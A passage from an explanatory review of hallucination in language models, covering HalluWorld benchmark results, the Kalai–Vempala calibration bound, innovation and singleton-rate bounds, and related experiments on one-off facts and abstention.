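The measured effect of private training depends on the reference. Graduate students rated claims from articles on 30 AI topics for whether each claim was correct and, separately, whether the source text supported it. On the 15 topics where both models had scored at least 50%, private training with ε = 16 reduced the share of correct claims from 0.51 to 0.43 and the share of supported claims from 0.54 to 0.32. On the 15 lower-scoring topics, correctness hardly changed (0.18 to 0.17), while support fell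 from 0.19 to 0.09. The sample is small, but on the higher-scoring topics, private training appeared to reduce support nearly three times as much as correctness.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Because the places don't exist, the model's claims about them can be checked only against the training data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

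### Worlds that a program can check

All of these references are incomplete or hard to search. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using artificial worlds small enough for a program to represent completely. The benchmark has 839 questions about maps with doors, keys, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about sessions in which an AI agent used a Linux command line. A simulator tracks every object on the maps, and a chess engine computes which pieces can capture which. The experimenters control V by deciding what the model sees. P ranks the model's own observations above the signposts and notice boards inside the world, some of which are wrong.

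The table shows hallucination rates for some of the models, which were current in spring 2026:

| Model | Maps | Chess | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

A low rate in one world is thus a poor predictor of the rates in the others. Rates also vary widely within a world. On the maps, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions about things it could see wrong, and 25.3% of questions about the consequences of actions.

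Because the experimenters control the world, they can change one thing at a time. Adding a line of text that misdescribed the chess position raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, although the correct board was still visible. On one map puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without it (28.4%). Such effects would be very hard to discover with Wikipedia as the reference.

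But the benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions about the chess board, GPT-4o was wrong 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. A wrong "yes" is a false claim about the board, so it fits the definition of hallucination, but most people would call it bad chess instead. The labels for the command-line questions are also less independent than those for the maps. GPT-5.4 wrote both the questions and their answers, using records of changes to the files, and also rated how answerable the questions were.

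### Claims that nobody can check

The definition counts only false claims, so a model can make something up without hallucinating if the reference doesn't cover it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and states that it has no capital. The model responds that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital as false and the claim about the population as unknown. The response is a hallucination because of the claims about the capital, and would not be one if the model had invented only the population.

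If only false claims count as hallucinations, the hallucination rate depends on the size of the reference. Suppose the reference W is a database, and a claim is true if the database implies it, false if the database implies its negation, and unknown otherwise. Deleting entries can make true or false claims unknown, but never the reverse. As the database shrinks, the hallucination rate can therefore only fall or stay the same, and it is zero when the database is empty. If unknown claims counted too, the rate could only rise or stay the same, and with an empty database every output containing an ordinary factual claim would be a hallucination. Under the false-only rule, a model could also lower its rate by making things up about obscure people and private lives, which references cover least.

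Liu and colleagues reply that a claim nobody can evaluate should be marked unknown or ambiguous, not automatically treated as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues' results support this, since penalising everything unsupported also penalises true details. Liu and colleagues concede that unknown claims may need separate rules. They also say that W for open-ended questions should be a bounded source with a fixed version, such as a Wikipedia snapshot, so that an evaluation measures consistency with that source and not absolute truth. This is reasonable, but we then learn little from a low hallucination rate if most of the model's output falls outside the snapshot.

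The simplest fix is to report unknown claims separately. If a fraction F of claims is false and a fraction U is unknown, the share of false claims under a complete reference would lie between F and F + U, because each unknown claim would turn out to be true or false. Some claims, such as one about Freedonia's population, might be neither. The range is not always informative because it is very wide when many claims are unknown, as they were in the sample that Song and colleagues had people check.

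Another approach is to ask questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Some *HalluWorld* maps contain sealed rooms that the model has never seen inside. The simulator records what is in them, so a lucky guess would be true according to W, but the benchmark still counts a definite answer as an error if the correct response is "can't determine". Treating a definite answer as a claim to have enough evidence catches fabrication that the original definition would miss. On the command-line questions about the limits of the evidence, even the best models were wrong 23.1% of the time. *HalluWorld* attributes this to models answering when they should have abstained, although the correct response to both sample questions it prints from this category is "contradicted".

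### Whether the framework explains anything

Liu and colleagues define hallucination as "inaccurate world modeling" and exclude cases where a model has a correct internal picture of the world but its training rewards confident-sounding answers. But their formula uses only outputs and the reference, so a false claim counts as a hallucination whatever the model's internal picture was like. They accept elsewhere that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by being overconfident. Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions would also count, even though the model can answer correctly when someone rephrases the question. The formula therefore defines false output, and the explanation in terms of world models is a separate hypothesis.

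They also respond to researchers who think hallucination is mainly a problem of calibration and abstention. In their example, an agent's picture of a web page is missing the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent may say that it doesn't know how to proceed, and the task still fails. But the agent has asserted nothing false, so by their own definition calibration has prevented the hallucination.

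Others object that summarisation, factual questions and agents each have their own working methods and don't need a common framework. Liu and colleagues answer that their framework explains why retrieving documents helps a lot with factual questions and little with running code. Retrieval changes V, and it helps when W consists of facts that documents contain. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't need the notation. The framework rules out very little, because a suitable choice of W, R and P can reproduce almost any verdict. Predictions have to come from evidence about how models behave when these parts change, which *HalluWorld* collects.

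In their limitations section, they describe the framework as "diagnostic", and this more modest claim holds up well. The framework works as a checklist that exposes choices people would otherwise leave unstated. For instance, having to write down W would have forced Ramesh and colleagues to choose between the whole training set, which their definition uses, and the single Wikipedia article their software used.

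## Hallucination as probability placed on non-facts

The definition by Liu and colleagues gives a verdict on one output at a time. Theorists who want to prove how often a model must hallucinate usually simplify the reference to a single set F of facts and count everything outside it as false. Let g be the model's distribution over texts, and let H contain every text outside F. The hallucination rate is then

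g(H) = Σ g(y), added up over all y in H

which is the probability that a text sampled from the model is not a fact. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so a theorem about g(H) can cover any language model, including designs that nobody has invented yet. But it does depend on F, and the theorems differ mainly in what they assume the training data reveal about F.

### Arbitrary facts

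Kalai and Vempala (2023) built the best-known framework of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is the claim that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. The theorem excludes systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, where a model can learn the underlying rule.

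They assume that each text makes at most one claim and that different wordings of a claim count as the same claim. This lets them treat both g and the distribution p that the training texts come from as distributions over claims. A text that makes no claim does not count as a hallucination. Their analysis does not include prompts, though *Why language models hallucinate* later extended it to prompts and abstention.

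Nobody knows p, so the framework includes a distribution over possible worlds, D_world, which generates p. The n training texts are then independent samples from p. The facts are simply the claims that p can produce:

F = {y : p(y) > 0}

The set O contains the claims that occur in the training data, and U contains the rest. The training data are free of errors by assumption, so every false claim is in U. U also contains every fact missing from the training data.

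Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that this framework has no semantic notion of truth. If p represents Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia counts as a fact, including its mistakes, and a true statement that isn't there counts as a hallucination. Factuality is therefore measured against the source of the training data, which is larger than the training data but may be much smaller than the set of all true statements.

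The theorem needs three assumptions about the possible worlds:

- Sparsity: no world contains more than K facts, and K is tiny compared with the number of plausible claims.
- Regular facts: given the training data, every unseen claim is equally likely to be a fact.
- Regular probabilities: given the training data, every unseen claim has the same expected probability under p.

Sparsity is easy to accept for lunches, because Wilkins ate far fewer things than she could have eaten. The most important assumption is regular facts, which means that the training data give no information about which unseen claims are true.

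### Missing mass and calibration

The missing mass, p(U), is the probability that the next text from the source makes a claim that the training data don't contain. One can't calculate it without knowing p, but the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, comes very close. Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate:

monofact rate = (number of claims that occur exactly once in the training data) / n

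The monofact rate is the share of training texts whose claim appears in no other training text. Each such claim would have been new to someone who had read only the other n − 1 texts, so the rate estimates how often the next text will make a new claim. With a million training texts, the estimate is within 0.0063 of the true missing mass with probability at least 95%, whatever p is.

Calibration also needs a new definition, because this model generates claims instead of forecasting rain. Group together all the claims to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average of p over the group. Miscalibration measures the departure from this. Writing B(y) for the group that contains y, and |B(y)| for its size,

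Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ | p(B(y)) / |B(y)| − g(y) |, added up over all claims y

Suppose there are only 102 plausible claims about yesterday's lunches. Three are true and make up 50%, 30% and 20% of what people write about lunch. The training data contain only the first two, so the missing mass is 0.20. Of the 100 unseen claims, one is true and 99 are false. The table compares four models.

| Model | Probabilities | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
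|---|---|---|---|
| Averager | 0.4 for each seen claim, 0.002 for each unseen one | 0 | 19.8% |
| Uniform | 1/102 for every claim | 0 | 97.1% |
| Parrot | 0.625 and 0.375 for the seen claims, 0 for the rest | 0.20 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.5 and 0.3 for the seen claims, 0.2 for the unseen truth | 0 | 0% |

The averager is calibrated because the two seen claims have an average probability of 0.4 and the 100 unseen ones have an average of 0.002. Its hallucination rate almost exactly equals the missing mass. The uniform model is just as well calibrated but hallucinates far more, so calibration doesn't limit how much a model can hallucinate. The parrot never hallucinates, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass.

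The oracle is both calibrated and truthful, so the paper's title can't be literally true of every model. But building the oracle would require knowing which of the 100 unseen claims is true, and under regular facts a guess would be right only one time in a hundred.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

The theorem generalises this example. Under all three assumptions, for any training method and any δ between 0 and 1,

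g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis(g, p) − 2K / (δ|U|)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the worlds that are still possible given the training data.

Suppose the missing mass is 0.20, miscalibration is 0.02, no world has more than a million facts (K = 10⁶), there are a billion unseen claims (|U| = 10⁹), and δ = 0.05. The last term is 2 × 10⁶ / (0.05 × 10⁹) = 0.04, so

g(H) ≥ 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.14

With at least 95% probability, at least 14% of what the model generates is false. In practice, one would know only the monofact rate. If that rate is 20% and there are a million training texts, the extra uncertainty lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 11%.

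The proof begins by splitting the model's probability on unseen claims into a false part and a true part:

g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

The hallucination rate must therefore be high if g(U) is large and g(F ∩ U) is small.

Calibration keeps g(U) large. Averaging p within the model's groups gives a new distribution q, and g(U) is at least q(U) − Mis(g, p). If no group mixes seen and unseen claims, q(U) equals p(U). If a group does mix them, averaging can shift probability from the unseen claims to the seen ones. But under regular probabilities, each unseen claim has an expected probability of at most 1/|U|, and there are at most K seen claims, so the expected shift is at most K/|U|.

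Regular facts and sparsity keep g(F ∩ U) small. At most K unseen claims are true, and every unseen claim is equally likely to be true, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. The expected probability that the model places on true unseen claims is therefore at most K/|U|, no matter how it distributes its probability over the unseen claims.

The two expected losses sum to at most 2K/|U|. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, which gives the last term of the bound.

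Regular probabilities is the assumption one would most like to drop, since some facts are obviously more popular than others. Without it, an unseen claim might have an expected probability as high as K/|U|, and the last term grows to K(n + 1)/(δ|U|). For a corpus of a million texts, this term is about 20,000 in the example. The lower bound on the hallucination rate is then roughly −20,000, which is uninformative because no rate is negative. The bound reaches zero with only eight training texts. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption, and bringing the last term back to 0.04 without it would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ unseen claims instead of a billion. That number isn't absurd for lunches, given how many people, dates, dishes and restaurants one can combine.

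Kalai and Vempala also relax regularity by letting some unseen claims be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the last term by r. In the example with a billion unseen claims, the bound reaches zero at r = 4.5. If people ate the same lunch every day, r would be very large, and a model that learned their habits might well hallucinate less.

In general, the bound cannot be improved much. Kalai and Vempala show this with a model like the averager, which generates seen facts most of the time and random unseen claims at the monofact rate. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

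### How much the bound explains

One can apply the bound to each type of fact separately. If half of all posts about lunches make a claim that occurs only once in the training data, about half of the claims a calibrated model generates about lunches should be hallucinations. References to books and articles should have a low monofact rate, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models so often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many facts.

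They also warn against reading the theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can train a model further after pretraining and accept worse calibration in return for fewer errors. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 are consistent with this, since its calibration on a multiple-choice exam was worse after reinforcement learning. But the theorem uses a different kind of calibration, which is intractable to measure for many models because it requires the total probability of every way of wording a claim.

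Pretraining also does not obviously lead to hallucination. It rewards a model for giving high probability to real text, and a model can do this quite well without hallucinating much. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the remaining 1%. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its training loss is at most 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is very little for a long document. However, it is badly miscalibrated. The argument that pretraining leads to hallucination therefore depends on pretrained models being calibrated. Some theoretical evidence suggests that minimising the loss tends to produce calibration in neural networks, though for a different architecture and a different version of calibration.

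### Innovation

The parrot avoids hallucination and is miscalibrated, but Das and Srivastava show that miscalibration is not the remedy. The property that matters is a simpler one they call innovation. A model innovates if g(U) > 0, meaning that it gives some probability to claims outside its training data.

A model that hallucinates must innovate, because every false claim is unseen. The converse holds with high probability. If a model innovates, there is some unseen claim that it might generate. Under sparsity and regular facts, that claim is true with probability at most K/|U|, so

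Pr[g(H) > 0] ≥ 1 − K/|U|

With a million facts and a billion unseen claims, this is 99.9%. The argument does not depend on calibration. Any calibrated model innovates if there is missing mass, but many badly calibrated models also innovate, and they hallucinate too. Within this framework, a model is guaranteed not to hallucinate only if it generates nothing new.

Das and Srivastava also prove bounds on the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ between K/|U| and 1,

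g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K / (δ|U|))

With the earlier numbers, this means there is a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new claims are false. The result doesn't depend directly on the size of the corpus or require the probabilities to be regular. More training data can reduce hallucination only if it leads the model to make new claims less often.

A second bound holds with the higher probability of 1 − K/|U|:

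g(H) ≥ g(U) / (K + 1)

When a model spreads its probability over many unseen claims, nearly all of them are false, and when it concentrates on only a few, those are almost certainly false too. The bound covers both cases but is very loose as a result. For K = 10⁶, it guarantees only that about one in a million new claims is false.

Das and Srivastava then convert the innovation rate back into missing mass, and this part is less useful. With probability at least 1 − δ,

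g(H) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1) − 1/(δ|U|) − Mis(g, p)

This bound doesn't get worse as the corpus grows, unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions. But in the example its first term is 0.0000002, so a miscalibration of 0.02 makes the bound uninformative. Miscalibration would have to be below about 0.00000018 for the bound to be useful. A developer who has the training data would do better to estimate g(U) directly, by sampling from the model and counting how often the output is new.

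Das and Srivastava tried this on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained simple n-gram models, which choose each word from the few words before it, and compared the share of outputs that were new with the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. The two shares tracked each other closely. But the judges decided only whether a string of words could be a review, so the experiment measured whether the output made sense, not whether it was true.

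### Testing one-off facts and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem more directly. They took film facts from the IMDb database, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more often than others to build training sets with different monofact rates. They trained each bigram model, which predicts each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 sampled facts and then used it to generate 10,000 new statements. Any statement that wasn't in the full list of true facts, such as one crediting *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan, counted as a hallucination.

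As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem's bound is below 100% at the top end because it subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and didn't check it strictly, so their result supports the direction of the relationship more than the formula.

They then changed miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. They gave extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training facts, or about 6%. This made the model overconfident about those facts and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. When they gave extra weight to every fact, the effect disappeared, because all the probabilities went back to what they had been.

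Miao and Kearns tested whether this carries over to neural networks by fine-tuning four small, older models on 10,000 invented biographies, at monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of T5-small's training, at a monofact rate of 27.65%, hallucination in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular detail stayed roughly the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

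The two GPT-2 models behaved differently. Repeating biographies late in training made them hallucinate more, while repeating biographies early reduced their hallucination by 8% to 10%. Repeating biographies both early and late made no difference to any of the models.

This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Greater miscalibration lowers that bound, but the rate itself need not fall. By the argument of Das and Srivastava, the rate should fall if the extra probability goes to claims from the training data and rise if it goes to new ones. The late repetition presumably shifted probability to training claims in the T5 models and to new claims in GPT-2, although Miao and Kearns didn't measure innovation and suggest that differences in architecture explain the results.

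Their results count against the usual practice of removing all duplicates from training data, since this leaves repeated facts appearing only once. But a model trained on some biographies ten times as often as others may keep generating them. Miao and Kearns also warn that too much repetition could damage a model's ability to learn general rules.

### What prior knowledge of the facts makes possible

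All of these bounds rely on regular facts, the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, ask what a learner would need to know about the facts to avoid hallucinating. They consider a fixed sample of training texts, unlike work on learning in the limit, where examples keep arriving forever. The learner succeeds if, for any tolerances ε and δ, enough training data guarantee that

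Pr[g(H) ≥ ε] ≤ δ

where the probability is over the random choice of training texts. As before, all the training texts are true. But F can now be any set of facts that includes everything the source produces, so a claim can be a fact even if the source would never produce it.

The answer depends on which models the learner may output. A proper learner must choose from a fixed class, such as all the models that one neural network can represent, while an improper learner may output any distribution.

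Proper learning fails even when there are just two models to choose from. In the construction by Wu and colleagues, claims are points between 0 and 1. One model generates random points from the left half and the other from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is a fact, but only a finite number of scattered points in the right half are. In the other world, the halves are swapped. Half of the training data comes from each side.

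If the number of scattered facts is large enough, the training data will probably contain no repeats, so a learner cannot tell the two worlds apart and can only guess. If it guesses wrong, the hallucination rate is 100%, because a random point has no chance of hitting one of the scattered facts. For any training-set size and any method of choosing, there is a world in which the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, even though the other model never hallucinates. In ordinary statistical learning, by contrast, the goal is only to get close to the source distribution, and a learner can always do nearly as well as the best of a finite set of models, up to a constant factor.

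An improper learner can avoid hallucinating by repeating its training data. Wu and colleagues object that this turns a generative model into a search engine, so they also require the model to be at least as informative as the source. One measure of informativeness is how much probability the model places outside the training data.

Both requirements are achievable if the learner knows in advance that F belongs to some class C of possible fact sets, and C isn't too flexible. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of claims for which C contains a fact set matching every possible way of labelling them true or false. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, then a training set of size on the order of

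(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough. The method keeps every fact set in C that is consistent with the training data. It then chooses the most informative model that would have a hallucination rate below ε under all of them.

For example, suppose the claims have the form "The museum was open on day t", and the museum is known to have opened once and later closed for good. Every possible fact set is an unbroken run of days, so the VC dimension is 2. If the training data include the claims for days 40 and 300, the museum must have been open on every day in between. A model can therefore generate "The museum was open on day 173" with no risk of error, even if that claim is not in the training data. If the museum might have opened and closed at random, the class would include every set of days, and the training data would give no information about day 173.

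The museum example violates regular facts, so the model can innovate without hallucinating. The example also suggests how demanding the result is. According to Wu and colleagues, the theorem applies if a neural network can specify the facts, since such networks have a finite VC dimension. But that dimension would be enormous for a large network, and someone must still know that the class contains the true set of facts. Wu and colleagues also call their method computationally inefficient. They compare it to training on human feedback, where a reward model similarly helps rule out non-facts.

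A proper learner can still fail when it has prior knowledge. Suppose two lists of 100 claims share exactly one claim, and the learner knows that one of the lists is the set of facts. It may output only a model that picks evenly from one list or the other. If the training data just repeat the shared claim, they don't show which list is true. In at least one of the two possible worlds, the learner then chooses the wrong list at least half the time, and the resulting model has a hallucination rate of 99%. An improper learner could safely output only the shared claim. To guarantee success for proper learners, Wu and colleagues also require, roughly, that the source reveal enough about the facts for a single allowed model to be safe under every fact set that remains plausible.

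### True claims that the source never made

One objection to the Kalai–Vempala framework is that it can count a true claim as a hallucination if the source of the training data never produces claims of that kind. A fact that is only missing from the training sample causes no problem, because the source could have produced it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) mentions that frontier models recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. If F contained only what the existing literature can produce, that counterexample would be a hallucination.

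Kalai and Vempala give two replies. First, they identify facts with the source's output only to simplify the notation. The proof works for any set F that includes the training data, so F could contain every true claim. Second, mathematics is systematic, so it falls outside the arbitrary claims that the theorem covers.

The first reply is correct but limited, since the theorem would still require unseen truths to be indistinguishable from unseen falsehoods. The second is reasonable for arithmetic, but many facts are neither fully arbitrary nor fully systematic. For example, if the training data include a report that Alexa Wilkins ate a sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, a model could infer that she has eaten there at some point, even if it never saw that claim. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts like this.

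Uzunoglu and colleagues deal with the middle ground by dividing the unseen claims in two. Most of them are arbitrary and satisfy the original assumptions. The rest form a frontier of plausible conjectures, each of which is true with a probability between α and β, given the training data. A discovery is a true claim from the frontier. For any model that generates frontier claims,

α / (1 − α) ≤ (expected discoveries) / (expected false frontier claims) ≤ β / (1 − β)

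If α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the model makes between one and four false conjectures for every discovery. More selective models make fewer, but every model stays within this range because the training data doesn't contain enough evidence to determine which conjectures are true.

One-off facts are then useful as well as harmful. If the model is calibrated, the corpus is large and the model's groups don't mix frontier claims with seen ones, the probability it gives to discoveries is at most β times the monofact rate. With a monofact rate of 0.20 and β = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.10. The floor depends on how much of its probability on unseen claims the model puts on the frontier. If that share is half, the floor is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.02. Neither α nor β can be determined from a training set, so these formulas don't predict how many discoveries a real model will make.

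Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction that more one-off facts should lead to more discoveries. They trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on more one-off facts consistently gave more correct answers, and differences in the diversity of the training data didn't explain this. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Repeating facts, which Miao and Kearns found reduces hallucination, may therefore also make a model less likely to make discoveries.

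## Errors as misclassification, and the option to abstain

The Kalai–Vempala theorem describes a model that generates claims without prompts, in a setting that gives no reason to abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, adds questions and the option to answer "I don't know" to the theory, as with a chatbot. The analysis first appeared in September 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

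They also derive their bound differently, by comparing generating an answer with the easier task of judging one. A calibrated model that reliably generates valid answers can also tell them from errors. So a calibrated model that can't tell valid answers from errors must generate errors.

### Valid and erroneous responses

Each prompt c has a finite set of plausible responses, which splits into a set V_c of valid responses, including abstentions, and a set E_c of erroneous ones. For hallucinations, the erroneous responses are the plausible ones that contain at least one falsehood.

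Suppose the prompt asks for the birthday of Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer, and the response must be a date or "I don't know". If her birthday is 3 May, then V_c has two members and E_c has 364, ignoring leap years.

Users send prompt c with probability μ(c), and the model gives response r with probability p̂(r | c). The error rate is

err = Σ μ(c) × p̂(r | c), added up over all erroneous pairs (c, r)

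The training data are dialogues with the same mix of prompts, and their distribution p contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues call the matching mix of prompts unrealistic, but they expect error rates to be even higher when the mixes differ. Mistakes in the training data would presumably raise error rates too.

Kalai and colleagues take the split between V_c and E_c as given, to avoid disputes about responses with several vague claims. Their theorems therefore hold for any kind of error, including misspellings and summaries that depart from their source, but they don't settle what counts as a hallucination. If one grader accepts "some time in spring" for Lindqvist's birthday and another doesn't, the same model has two error rates, and the theory doesn't determine which is correct.

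### The "Is it valid?" test

The task is to label prompt-response pairs as valid or erroneous. Half of the pairs come from the training distribution, so their responses are valid. In the other half, the prompt is drawn the same way, but the response is picked uniformly at random from the erroneous ones.

Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test. Let m be the smallest number of erroneous responses that any prompt has. The classifier labels a response r to a prompt c valid if the model's probability p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/m, and erroneous otherwise. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, which is the probability each wrong date would have if one were picked uniformly at random. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label.

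Theorem 2 in the paper relates the two rates. For any model, if p contains no errors,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − v/m − δ

Here v is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has, and δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of pairs above the threshold. Theorem 1 is the special case without prompts, where V and E are sets of whole texts:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose Lindqvist's birthday is the only question, and the training distribution gives the date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. The table shows how the bound behaves for four models.

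| Model | Probabilities | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea | 0.1 for "I don't know", the rest spread evenly over 365 dates | 0.900 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Sure of a wrong date | 0.1 for "I don't know", 0.9 for 4 May | 0.903 | 0.9 | −0.003 | 0.900 |
| Always abstains | 1 for "I don't know" | 0.900 | 0.9 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Knows the date | 0.1 for "I don't know", 0.9 for 3 May | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |

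The first model gives each date a probability of about 0.0025, just below the threshold of 0.0027. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up 45% of the test. For this model, the bound is very close to the actual error rate. The second model is wrong just as often, but its δ is so large that the bound is useless.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately.

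Above the threshold, the rule's only mistakes are the errors it accepts. The model generates each of these with probability greater than 1/m, so each adds more than μ(c)/m to the error rate. The test divides half of the prompt's weight equally among at least m errors, so each adds at most μ(c)/(2m) to the misclassification rate. Each of these mistakes therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

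Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid responses that the rule rejects. Let B be the set of all pairs below the threshold. The training distribution contains only valid responses, and half of the test examples come from it, so p(B) is twice the contribution of B to the misclassification rate. The model's own probability on B is at least p(B) − δ. At most v/m of this probability goes to valid responses, because each prompt has at most v of them and each one in B has probability at most 1/m. Errors therefore receive at least p(B) − δ − v/m. Adding the bounds for the two sides gives the theorem.

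For the uninformed model, B contains all 365 dates. Both p(B) and p̂(B) are 0.9, but the model assigns the correct date a probability of only 0.0025.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Suppose 95% of what a model generates is above the threshold, but only 90% of the training text is, so δ = 0.05. One could then multiply the model's probabilities above the threshold by a factor s slightly below 1, and rescale everything so that each prompt's probabilities still add up to 1. This would lower the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p̂(r | c) over the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that

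δ = |d(loss)/ds| at s = 1

If δ isn't zero, a small rescaling reduces the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to represent such a rescaling, which seems safe for a large neural network.

This is a much weaker kind of calibration than the one in the Kalai–Vempala theorem, since it compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. It is also easier to measure, because an auditor can sample the training text and the model's output and compare the share of each that is above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this trivial, which is true for birthdays. However, the threshold depends on the number of plausible errors, and nobody knows that number for an open-ended question.

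### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound is useful only if we know how badly the language model would do on the test, and for some facts we can derive this from theory. In the arbitrary-facts model, each prompt has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other prompts. Each time a prompt appears in the training text, it is followed by the correct answer with a probability fixed for that prompt, and otherwise by an abstention.

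The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Abstentions don't count as answers. Theorem 3 states that, for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that a trained model can't depend on the correct answer to a prompt that its training data never answer. That answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. Suppose the rule accepts a fraction f of the possible dates. It will reject the correct date with probability 1 − f and accept a random wrong one with probability f. These average to ½ whatever f is, so the rule does no better than a coin toss on these prompts. Such prompts therefore contribute to the overall error rate half the probability that a new training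 example would answer a prompt not answered in the training data. That probability is a form of missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates it.

For birthdays, with sr = 0.20 and a hundred million training examples (N = 10⁸), the bound is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A calibrated model must therefore get at least about 18% of birthday prompts wrong. The bound weakens with less data, falling to about 0.08 − δ with a million examples and becoming negative with a hundred thousand.

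The bound is also nearly the best possible. The second half of the theorem describes an algorithm with δ = 0 and, with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr / (max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

which is about 0.20 in this example. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For the remaining prompts, it abstains as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks a date at random.

This algorithm gets every singleton right because it has seen each one once. All its errors come from prompts that the training data never answered. The number of singletons only helps estimate how many such prompts there will be.

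Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The first percentage, the singleton rate, is a share of the mentions in the data, not of the people mentioned. Suppose the data mention one celebrity's birthday 91 times and nine other people's birthdays once each. Then 90% of the birthdays appear once, but the singleton rate is 9/100. The error rate also gives more weight to popular prompts, so it isn't the share of people whose birthdays the model gets wrong.

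Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Errors that come from a poor model

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because a model can also misclassify responses when it can't represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. Consider two equally common prompts:

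- "She lost it and was completely out of…", which should continue "her mind".
- "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should continue "his mind".

Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. That completion is correct for only one of them, so the model's error rate is at least ½ even with unlimited data.

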